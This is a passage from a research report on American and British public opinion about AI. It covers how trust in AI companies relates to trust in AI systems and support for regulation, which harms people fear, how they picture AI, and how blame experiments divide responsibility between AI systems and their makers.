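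But the overlap could arise without companies' reputations affecting trust in their products, because some people seem to trust nearly everything they are asked about and others nearly nothing. Trust in industry was as closely related to trust in governments (0.68) as to trust in AI, and trust in governments was closely related to trust in AI (0.62). Among people with equal trust in governments, the published correlations imply that trust in industry and trust in AI correlate at only about 0.43, or 19% shared variation. This estimate may be too low, since the survey presented governments as another "part" of AI systems, and someone who dislikes AI might give every part a low rating.

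Distrust of the companies was less closely related to expecting harm from AI. The survey measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States and future generations. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.39 with trust in industry, so the two shared about 15% of their variation. People who distrusted the companies were somewhat more likely to expect harm from AI, but many who expected harm must have had moderate or high trust in the companies.

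### Slowing AI and banning it

Bullock and colleagues also examined how each kind of trust relates to support for slowing AI and for specific bans. They measured support for slowing AI by asking about public campaigns and government regulation to slow it. They measured support for bans by asking about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentience in robots or AIs. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported regulation to slow AI, and between 63% and 70% supported each of the bans.

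The researchers used regressions, which estimate how well each factor predicts an answer while holding the others constant. Age, gender, politics and other background characteristics explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in policy views. Adding trust in government, industry and AI technologies raised the share to 20% to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

The table below shows how much support changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. Changes in support are also in standard deviations.

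| Factor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, with perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in industry | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

When the model includes perceived risk, distrust of industry still predicts support for slowing AI but no longer predicts support for bans. Distrust of AI technologies predicts both, about equally. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the two industry coefficients, −0.14 and 0.05, differ by nearly five standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The link between distrust of industry and support for bans was weak even before perceived risk was added. It was no longer significant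 when the researchers replaced their three-item measure of trust in government with a single question.

These results make sense if people see a slowdown as a check on developers and a ban as a response to the technology. Someone who thinks OpenAI is rushing may want to slow it down, but might drop the demand if more careful people took over. Someone who thinks nobody should build an AI smarter than humans won't care who is building it, and the trusted-builder test is meant to identify this attitude.

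Another reading is that distrust of companies makes people expect more harm, which makes them support bans. The final regression would miss this effect because it compares people who expect the same amount of harm. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter most through its effect on perceived risk. The survey didn't ask people why they supported a policy, so its results don't show which reading is correct.

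The coefficients for perceived risk are probably too high. Some people agree with almost any statement, which would explain why 71% supported regulation to slow AI, yet 37% opposed it when the survey reversed the statement. Such people will agree both that AI is harmful and that it should be banned, which exaggerates the link between perceived risk and support for bans. They will also agree that they trust chatbots, which makes the link between distrust of AI and support for bans look weaker than it is.

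People who trusted government more were more supportive of restrictions, whereas the other two kinds of trust had the opposite effect. This may be because the measure mostly concerned whether governments are able to regulate AI, and people have little reason to support a rule they think nobody can enforce.

### What a single survey can't show

The AIMS supplement surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether distrust of a company causes distrust of its systems. One person may read that a company has disbanded its safety team and begin to doubt its chatbot. Another may catch the chatbot inventing a drug dosage and decide that the company is careless. A third may distrust both because they already distrusted big institutions. All three could give the same survey answers. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test cause and effect, and they call for experiments. Researchers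 could, for example, tell half of the respondents about a company's misconduct and then ask everyone how much they trust its chatbot and a rival's.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) covers a later AIMS wave, from November and December 2024, but reports nothing on trust in companies. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results from either. Without newer results, the regressions describe only American opinion in mid-2023, when chatbots were new to most people.

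In the 2024 wave, the researchers put the same questions to 1,099 Americans from their usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, the company that recruits for Global Dialogues. In the Prolific group, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. The Prolific group also saw AI as less of a threat, and differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain the gap. These results are another reason to think that Global Dialogues overstates trust in AI.

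### Confidence in those who develop and govern AI

The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries suggests a closer link between trust in AI and trust in the people behind it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) summarizes the survey's statistical model of trust in AI, which uses data from late 2024 and early 2025. The strongest predictor was confidence in the organisations that develop AI and in the adequacy of its regulation, with a coefficient of 0.62. The coefficient was 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks.

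This doesn't mean that trust in AI depends mainly on AI companies. The measure combines confidence in developers with confidence in laws and safeguards, so a person could score highly because she expects regulators to restrain untrustworthy companies. It also overlaps with trust in AI itself, since believing that organisations develop, regulate and use AI responsibly is much of what people mean by "I trust AI". In the model, confidence influences trust, but the researchers questioned people only once, as in AIMS, so trust could also influence confidence.

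Trust in AI seems to depend more on confidence in the safeguards around it than on general trust in institutions. Lucau and colleagues compared Denmark and Romania, which differ widely in institutional trust. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes tended to trust their national parliament, compared with 25% of Romanians. Yet in the KPMG survey, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did (4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and rated the safeguards around it as more adequate (4.2 against 3.7).

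Greater use didn't go with greater trust either, since Denmark had the highest share of generative AI users in the European Union and Romania the lowest. But two countries are too few to establish a rule, and the online samples were not equally representative. In Romania, 56% of respondents had a degree, compared with 45% in Denmark, and the survey's report says its samples in emerging economies contained too many young, urban and university-educated people.

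In the KPMG model, concern about risk barely predicted trust, but perceived risk was the best predictor of policy views in AIMS. The surveys asked different questions, which could explain the contrast. People may also decide whether to rely on AI by looking at the institutions around it, and whether to stop it by thinking about how bad the consequences could be.

### Why did Democrats and Republicans change places?

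American politics since 2024 provides a rough test of whether opinions of AI follow opinions of its developers. In late 2024, the Rutgers researchers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By July 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed, at 46%. The surveys had 4,767 and 5,154 respondents, respectively. The 2026 sample was not random, but the researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain two changes of this size in opposite directions.

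The AIMS data fit this timeline. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans on advanced AI, though political views made no difference to support for slowing it.

Company reputations have shifted in the same direction. Axios reported that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the most visible brands in America, was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The average gap between the parties was only 2.3 points for the ten highest-rated companies, according to a separate Axios article (2026). Partisan gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

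Some coverage exaggerated the change. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but a gap between two parties' scores doesn't show that either score is low. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

Changes in the chatbots can't easily explain the reversal, since voters of both parties use much the same ones. But the parties could react differently to the same news. Axios notes that younger voters lean left and are more worried about entry-level jobs, and 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. Worry about jobs and wages might explain why Democrats lost confidence, but not why Republicans gained it.

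Politics doesn't affect every AI company alike. Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI, but it angered President Donald Trump's administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the 2026 poll, its partisan gap was one point, and it ranked 15th for reputation, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The poll hadn't included Anthropic before, so nobody knows whether the dispute changed its standing with either party.

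Tesla is a clearer case of a company whose reputation suffered from its leader's politics. Axios (2025) reported that Tesla's reputation ranking fell from 8th in 2021 to 95th in 2025 and that it came last for "character". Axios linked the fall to Elon Musk's political activism and noted that Republicans viewed his companies more favourably than Democrats did.

These are all opinions of companies, and opinions of AI may have changed for a different reason. Trump has embraced AI, so a Republican could come to like it because of him without having a view of OpenAI. Trust in regulators has also changed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February 2026 that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The same voters changed their opinions of the president, the companies and the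 regulators at about the same time, so the polls can't separate the effects of each.

Pollsters could test some of these explanations by asking Democrats and Republicans how much they trust Claude and ChatGPT. If people judge AI systems by their developers' politics, the gap between the parties should be much wider for ChatGPT than for Claude. If they are following the president's enthusiasm for AI in general, the gap should be about the same for both.

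The reversal in confidence has not led to a large disagreement about policy. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey also found that majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little. Shawn Patterson Jr. of the center calls the demand for regulation "not a partisan issue".

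The AIMS regressions would predict a similarly small difference. The 12-point gap in confidence between the parties is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Even with the larger coefficient of −0.37 for trust in AI technologies, a gap of that size would predict a difference of about four points in support for slowing AI, close to the five-point difference that Rutgers found on regulation. The comparison is loose because the two surveys worded their questions differently, but it suggests that turning either party against regulation would take a much larger change in trust in AI than has occurred so far.

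## What do people fear will happen, and who would be responsible?

Hacking, scams, false information and job loss rank near the top when pollsters show Americans a list of possible harms from AI. Human extinction and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) rank lower, though a third of Americans now see a high risk of extinction. Most of the leading fears involve people who use AI to do harm or employers who use it to replace staff, so they are not clearly fears of AI developers or of the AI systems themselves.

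The four routes to harm (harm that developers intend or accept, an AI acting against careful developers' aims, misuse, and carelessness) help show whom each fear is aimed at. None of the researchers sorted fears this way, so the sorting is this report's own.

### British fears in 2019

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel that a market research company ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to match the UK population. Respondents read eight one-sentence claims about what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful, drawn from Cave and Dihal's analysis of about 300 works. They rated each claim on two ten-point scales, one from concerned to excited and the other from unlikely to likely. The percentages below count only people who chose one of the three points at the relevant end of the scale.

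| Claim | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Machines replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| People come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| AI strengthens the country's military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |

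More people were concerned about replacement by machines than about powerful computers, but the comparison is imperfect. The claim about replacement covered relationships and socialising as well as jobs, which Cave and colleagues call an oversight, so it is unclear how many of the 51% were thinking of work. The claim about power was vague enough that one respondent might have pictured a robot uprising and another a computer that beats everyone at chess. Only about a fifth expected powerful computers to affect them in their lifetime, compared with a third or more for replacement.

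Neither claim mentions anyone who builds or sells AI, but some respondents did when the survey asked about influence. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and the researchers asked them why. Some thought that nothing could stop the technology. Others named the people they believed were in charge. One expected companies to "go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks", and another wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence."

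That last remark is clearly about developers, and "maniacs" suggests recklessness more than greed. The respondent may also distrust the systems, since someone who calls the creators of AI maniacs presumably thinks they are creating something dangerous. Cave and colleagues report that "several" answers criticised big business but give no count. Asking people about influence also encourages them to talk about whoever has it. The same respondents had just rated their concern about computers, so whether they were thinking of machines or of people depended partly on what they were asked.

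Some people in the survey expressed fear without saying what or whom they feared. When the researchers asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 7.7% expressed anxiety, and 36 of them gave only a short reply such as "scary" or "creepy". Fourteen people mentioned fiction, most often the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but that is too few to show whether films shape these fears.

### American fears in 2025 and 2026

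In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems. *Study Report*, by Travis M., ranks misinformation first, followed by scams and manipulation, the use of AI for authoritarian control, job loss, and concentration of power. Superintelligence came 13th.

Only the top three concerns clearly rank above the rest, because the margins of error of many neighbouring items overlap. On average, respondents were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except the possibility of AI itself suffering. People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Travis M. interprets this as a general level of concern about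 AI. Part of the pattern could also come from respondents who tend to choose the same point on a scale whatever the question.

*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 21 October 2026) reports the results of a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos. In the poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. Fewer saw a high risk of greater economic inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%).

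The 33% who saw a high risk of extinction don't necessarily think it's likely. "High risk" can mean that something will probably happen or that it would be terrible if it did, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that high. 40% of Democrats chose "high risk", compared with 24% of Republicans. The gap was wider on inequality, at 66% to 36%. In Clearer Thinking's survey, conservatives were also a little less concerned about inequality than progressives, although overall concern did not vary with politics.

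*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, conducted on 24–28 September. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In the ABC poll, by contrast, extinction was 32 points below job loss. The two results are compatible because people can want the government to guard against a disaster they think unlikely, as it does when it inspects nuclear power stations, and because an AI could escape human control without killing everyone.

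Two respondents quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describe different concerns about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, worries most about job loss and imagines self-driving trucks running day and night on the nearby interstate. He also brings up *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, and talks about AI as if it developed by itself, saying, "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, focuses on companies and politicians instead, complaining that the government will "allow these companies to do whatever they want".

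### Sorting the fears

| Feared outcome | Survey result | Most likely route to harm | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure systems | 73% see a high risk (ABC poll) | Misuse, or an AI acting against its developers' aims | Criminals or hostile states, unless the AI acted unprompted |
| Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control | 1st to 3rd of 16 (Travis M.) | Misuse | Propagandists, fraudsters and governments |
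| Job loss | 65% see a high risk (ABC poll); 4th of 16 (Travis M.) | No good fit | Employers, developers, governments or nobody |
| People can't make decisions without AI | 62% see a high risk (ABC poll) | Accepted by developers, if they encourage dependence | Developers, and perhaps the users |
| A few people or firms gain too much power | 5th of 16 (Travis M.) | Intended or accepted by developers, or misuse | Whoever controls the most advanced AI |
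| AI treats some groups unfairly | 10th of 16 (Travis M.) | Carelessness | Developers, and organisations that use the system |
| Superintelligence harms humanity | 13th of 16 (Travis M.) | Any of the four | Depends on the cause |
| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk (ABC poll) | Any of the four | Depends on the cause |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 45% concerned (Cave and colleagues, UK) | An AI acting against its developers' aims, or carelessness | The claim names nobody |

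The three highest concerns in Clearer Thinking's ranking are about misuse, and so, probably, is much of the worry about hacking. A person who fears that a fraudster will clone her son's voice and ask her for money may trust the company that made the software. She may also think the software works very well, which makes the fraud possible.

The most extreme outcomes are the hardest to sort by who would be responsible. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity because a ruler ordered it to, because its developers gave it a badly chosen goal, or because it acquired a goal that nobody wanted or detected. Developers might also knowingly accept the danger to get ahead of a rival. The 33% in the ABC poll may include people who imagine each of these scenarios, and others who have never thought about how extinction would happen.

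### Why job loss fits neither kind of distrust

Job loss ranks high in both recent surveys that list it, but fear of job loss is weak evidence of distrust of developers or of systems. Theusch could lose his job to the self-driving trucks he pictures even if engineers he trusted completely built them and the trucks always did exactly what they were told. His job would be safer if the trucks were unreliable, since no haulage firm would replace him with a truck that couldn't find its destination.

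An employer who replaces staff with AI may be using it just as the maker intended, so "misuse" is a poor description too. A copywriter who believes that an AI company knows its product will put her out of work, and sells it for that purpose, has reason to doubt the company's benevolence. A colleague may resent only the manager who bought the software. Another may see automation as something that just happens, like a drought, and hold nobody responsible.

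All three would tell a pollster that they fear job loss. To find out whether they distrust developers, the pollster would also have to ask whether AI companies could and should do anything about it.

### Why did extinction do badly as a campaign message?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which fears would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025 using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

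Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics", but their own breakdown shows that it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method has an advantage over Clearer Thinking's scale because people can't give every message a high rating, but it measures only relative appeal. A respondent terrified of all six dangers would still have to pick some messages as the least compelling. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone might also doubt that a petition would help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, so the low score doesn't show that few people fear that.

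Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its overall score. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score for the mental health theme. Without it, people chose the theme's messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. The extinction messages might have done better with different wording.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. Many respondents may simply have thought extinction unlikely. The researchers want more public pressure for AI regulation and take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction theme fail.

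The success of the messages about children is harder to interpret. In focus groups, people repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides drew public attention to the influence of chatbots. A parent who fears a similar death may think that a company designed its chatbot to keep children talking regardless of the consequences, that it tested the chatbot badly, or that nobody can predict what a chatbot will tell a distressed child. The first is a reason to distrust the developers, the third is a reason to distrust the system, and the second is a reason to distrust both.

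Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, rather than as a problem in itself. They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, in which poorer respondents worried more about AI, and on separate research in which poorer people trusted institutions less. In the five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A focus-group member from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only "dollar signs" and wanted to put AI into everything.

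If this account is right, some fear of AI is really resentment of an economic system that AI companies are part of. The evidence is indirect, because the link with income comes from different surveys and could have other causes. For example, poorer people may worry more about AI because losing a job would hurt them more.

The message test and Clearer Thinking's ranking both date from October 2025. By the time of the Associated Press poll a year later, leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Messages about existential risk might do better if researchers repeated the test now.

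### How a list of answers can create or hide a target

People answering a poll can rate only the fears it lists. Clearer Thinking's researchers searched the internet for common concerns about AI and added some they had heard themselves. Six of the 16 items mainly describe people who misuse AI, such as fraudsters, propagandists and students who cheat. Only the item on superintelligence clearly raises the possibility that an AI might act against its makers' wishes. No item describes a company rushing to release unsafe AI, though the item on bias mentions flawed design.

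The survey's list had no item for corporate negligence, so someone whose greatest fear is that OpenAI will cut corners could not record it. She might have rated superintelligence or concentration of power highly, or neither. If the list had included several kinds of corporate negligence, one of them might have come first, and the headline would then have been that Americans fear AI companies. The list also omitted data centres and children's access to unsuitable material, both of which drew more attention while the survey was under way.

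The wording of a survey item can also suggest who is to blame. The ABC poll's "AI hacking secure computer systems" presents AI as the hacker, while Clearer Thinking's item on scams describes AI as something people use to commit a crime. A respondent who says there is a high risk of AI hacking may still be thinking of criminals using a chatbot, and the 73% includes any who were. Reading that figure as fear of rogue machines would therefore overstate distrust of AI systems themselves.

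"Control" is especially ambiguous. An AI that obeyed Mark Zuckerberg perfectly would be under human control, so a respondent who wants the government to ensure such control may be worried about the machine but not its owner. Another may take "human control" to mean control by the public, and worry about Zuckerberg too. The ABC item on decisions concerns people who have come to depend on AI, and Clearer Thinking's item on ceding control, which came seventh, describes people gradually handing over more decisions. Both could happen with an AI that its developers fully control.

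A single survey item can even include several targets of fear. About half of Clearer Thinking's participants read a long description of each problem. For superintelligence, they first read a warning that a single person who controlled such an AI might control the world. They then read a question about whether anyone could control it, with the example of an inventor who tells it to make as much money as possible. A participant who was "extremely concerned" may have feared the person in control, the inventor or the AI itself.

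The long description of concentration of power also involves AI companies more directly. The short version refers to individuals, corporations or governments that monopolise AI, while the long one describes a vast workforce of AIs serving one company's goals. Across all 16 problems, people who read the long versions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the two groups on this item alone would give only a rough idea of whether people are more afraid when a company is to blame, because the descriptions differ in other ways too.

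A cleaner experiment would change only the subject of the sentence. Half of the respondents could rate the risk that "developers lose control of an AI" and the other half the risk that "an AI escapes its developers' control". Both groups could then say in their own words who or what would be most responsible. If the answers differed much between the groups, pollsters would know that the wording had influenced who or what people held responsible.

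### Do people picture AI as a tool or an agent?

Open questions don't limit people to a fixed list of answers, though they still steer them towards some subjects. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, phrased as "AI is like...", and the reason for their choice. They recruited about 1,000 people through Prolific in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors.

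A language model turned each metaphor into a set of numbers representing its meaning, and a program grouped metaphors with similar numbers. The researchers then combined the 50 groups into 20 clusters by hand. The largest were tools and brains (10% each), search engines (9%), assistants and robots (8% each) and computers (7%). The smallest was thieves, with 57 answers, or 0.5%.

The clusters can be roughly divided into tools and agents, although Cheng and colleagues didn't divide them this way. About 35% of the metaphors compared AI to something people use or consult, such as a calculator, a library or a mirror. About 33% compared it to something that acts, such as an assistant, a child, a genie or a god. The rest were either harder to place, such as brains, plants and unexplored oceans, or fell outside all 20 clusters.

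People who described AI as an agent did not necessarily see it as a threat. The agent they described most often was an assistant, who does what someone else asks. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score each metaphor's warmth, meaning how friendly and well-intentioned it made AI seem. Metaphors of AI as a thief were the only cluster with a negative average. Some individual answers were more uneasy, such as one that compared AI to a tame wolf, but few people described a machine that had turned against its makers.

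The share of these metaphors that were human-like rose by 34% over the period. The researchers measured this by calculating whether "he" or "she" would be more probable than "it" if a pronoun replaced "AI" in each answer. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. The average warmth score rose by 41% and the average competence score fell by 8%, though these are changes in how a computer scored the texts, not in how many people hold a view.

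In Ryan's terms, people who see AI as a friend could feel betrayed by it, while those who see it as a calculator could only be disappointed. The trend therefore makes distrust of AI as an agent easier to imagine, but the rise in warmth suggests people weren't becoming more afraid of it. The study ended in August 2024, before much of the recent decline in Americans' opinion of AI, and Prolific's members seem to have more experience with AI than most people.

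The thief metaphor shows why a fear that seems to be about a machine may be about its makers. People who described AI as a thief trusted it less, even after the researchers accounted for how often they used AI and for their age, sex and race. One wrote that AI passes off other people's writing and drawings as original and was "Also created to steal jobs". But developers choose the books and pictures they train an AI on, and if it was created to steal jobs, somebody created it for that purpose. Another respondent expected AI to be useful mainly to "companies that already make too much money". The question was about how AI works, so most people had no reason to mention companies, and they may have had companies in mind even though none appear in the 20 clusters.

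## When an AI does harm, whom do people blame?

When people read about harm an AI helped cause, they usually blame the humans involved more than the AI, though many blame the AI too. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility in cases modelled on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. On average, participants assigned 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

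In blame experiments, researchers describe a specific harm and ask about each party involved. This separates views of the machine from views of its makers, which most polls about fear don't do.

### How a blame experiment works

Participants read a short story in which an AI contributes to harm and say how much blame each party deserves. The researchers write several versions of the story that differ in one feature, such as whether the victim dies, and give each participant one at random. If the people who read one version blame the developer much more than the others do, that feature is probably the reason.

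Researchers measure blame in two ways. Some ask participants to rate each party separately, so a participant can blame everyone fully. Others ask participants to divide 100% among the parties, so anyone who gives the AI more has to give someone else less. The choice matters when studying whether people who blame an AI blame its developers less, because the second method forces a trade-off that people might not otherwise make.

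*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) used separate ratings from 0 to 6 in three experiments with a total of 1,153 US residents. In the first, a technology firm's AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the others, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor's symptoms are not urgent, and Taylor either gets medication after a long wait or dies without proper care. Each participant read that the AI gave no reason for its decision, an ordinary reason such as lack of experience, or a discriminatory reason such as Taylor being a woman.

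The discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer most, for the firm or hospital less, and for the AI hardly at all. Taylor's death increased blame for all three, but mainly for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers design a system's explanations and a hospital decides whether to rely on the system.

### Who blames the machine?

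Blame for the AI depended much more on whether participants thought a machine could deserve blame. Lima and colleagues asked them to explain their ratings and sorted 993 of the answers, some into more than one group. In 417 answers, participants pointed to the AI's own part in the decision, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. In 443, participants stressed that people had made the AI or that it only followed its programming. In 174, they rejected the idea of blaming software and gave the AI almost no blame.

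An average rating for the AI therefore hides a split in opinion. Many people seem to agree with Ryan that a machine can't be answerable for what it does, while many others blame it as they would a person. People's explanations and the details of the story together accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, while the story details alone accounted for 3%. The 44% is inflated because some explanations only repeat the rating, as when someone who gave the AI a high score writes that the system is to blame.

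In their third experiment, Lima and colleagues also tried to make the AI seem more independent by telling some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely affected how independent people thought the AI was, so the experiment could not show whether people would blame a more independent AI more. People's ideas about what a computer is may be too firm for one sentence in a story to change.

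Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found similar reasoning when people explained their judgements of real-world wrongs. Participants more often said that an AI was programmed and so hadn't meant the result. They saw humans as acting on purpose, unless they thought the person had made a mistake.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. Some participants read about a moral violation by the AI, and others read a version without it. Reading about the violation made people judge the AI's actions as more wrong, but it did not change their view of the organisation, the programmer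 or the users.

The conflict with Lima and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. Shank and DeSanti asked about wrongness, and participants may think that a programmer who never intended a racist result did nothing wrong but still deserves blame for not checking. Their cases were also less clear-cut. Even among people who read about a violation, only 43.5% were sure that one had occurred, whereas there is little doubt when a hospital AI gives a patient's sex as its reason for making her wait.

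### What happens when a human shares the controls?

The best-known experiments concern automated cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. The main driver steers, and a backup driver should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either driver can be a human or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine steers and the human watches, while with Toyota's Guardian the roles are reversed.

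When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, whether it was a human or a machine. When both made errors, with the main driver staying on course towards the pedestrian and the backup doing nothing, participants blamed the human more. In the first two studies, with 786 and 382 participants, this gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility.

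Participants blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human, even though it did the same thing. In the first study, the machine's blame rating was 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when a human was the backup and 53 when a human was the main driver. In the second study, the rating fell from 76 for a fully automated car to 60 and 49 when a human shared control. Participants rated the human and the machine separately, so they could blame the human without lowering the machine's rating.

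The effect was smaller in some of the later studies. The gap between human and machine was about 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five. In the last two studies it was about 11 and 3 points, and the smallest gap came from the largest sample (2,000 people). People consistently blamed the human more, but it's hard to say how large the gap would be after a real crash.

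Awad and colleagues see signs of the same tendency in news coverage. After a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in 2016 and killed its driver, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it.

These studies don't show whether people blame the car and its maker differently. Each participant rated either the car or the company that designed it, and Awad and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings under the name "industry". In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that the public would tend to absolve "technology—and thus car manufacturers" of blame. The "thus" holds only if people treat the two alike. A person might well excuse the car but be furious with the company that sold it. The researchers collected the ratings needed to calculate separate averages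 for car and company, which would show whether people do this.

### Does a human-like AI take blame away from its company?

Joo tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, and whether they then blame humans less. In the survey of 180 people, participants who thought the AI could plan, make intentional decisions or feel emotions gave it a larger share of the responsibility. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, the AI's share was about 4 percentage points larger and the company's about 3 percentage points smaller. Those results are correlations, so Joo followed them with two experiments.

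In the first experiment, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Half the time, the story gave the AI a personality. In the vaccine story, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking, drinks coffee and has a dog. Participants rated each party separately. In the second experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the parties. In the human-like version, the AI was Tony, a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions.

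| Party | Separate ratings (1–7): plain AI | Separate ratings (1–7): human-like AI | Shares of 100%: plain AI | Shares of 100%: human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6% | 10% |
| Programmer | 5.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Company | 5.6 | 6.0 | 29% | 23% |
| The company's AI management team | – | – | 31% | 30% |
| Government | 5.0 | 5.2 | 11% | 11% |

People blamed the AI more if it was human-like, both when they had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties and when they could blame each party as much as they liked. They blamed the company less only when they had to divide a fixed total. Without that limit, they blamed the company slightly more if the AI was human-like, although the increase could be due to chance. Dividing a fixed total can therefore make a company seem to have escaped blame when people are just blaming more parties.

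The evidence that the company's share fell is also weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The results for the AI and the company were barely significant, and neither would have been significant in the usual two-sided test. Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat but calls the findings an initial indication. Joo also points out that the company still received more blame than the AI in every version.

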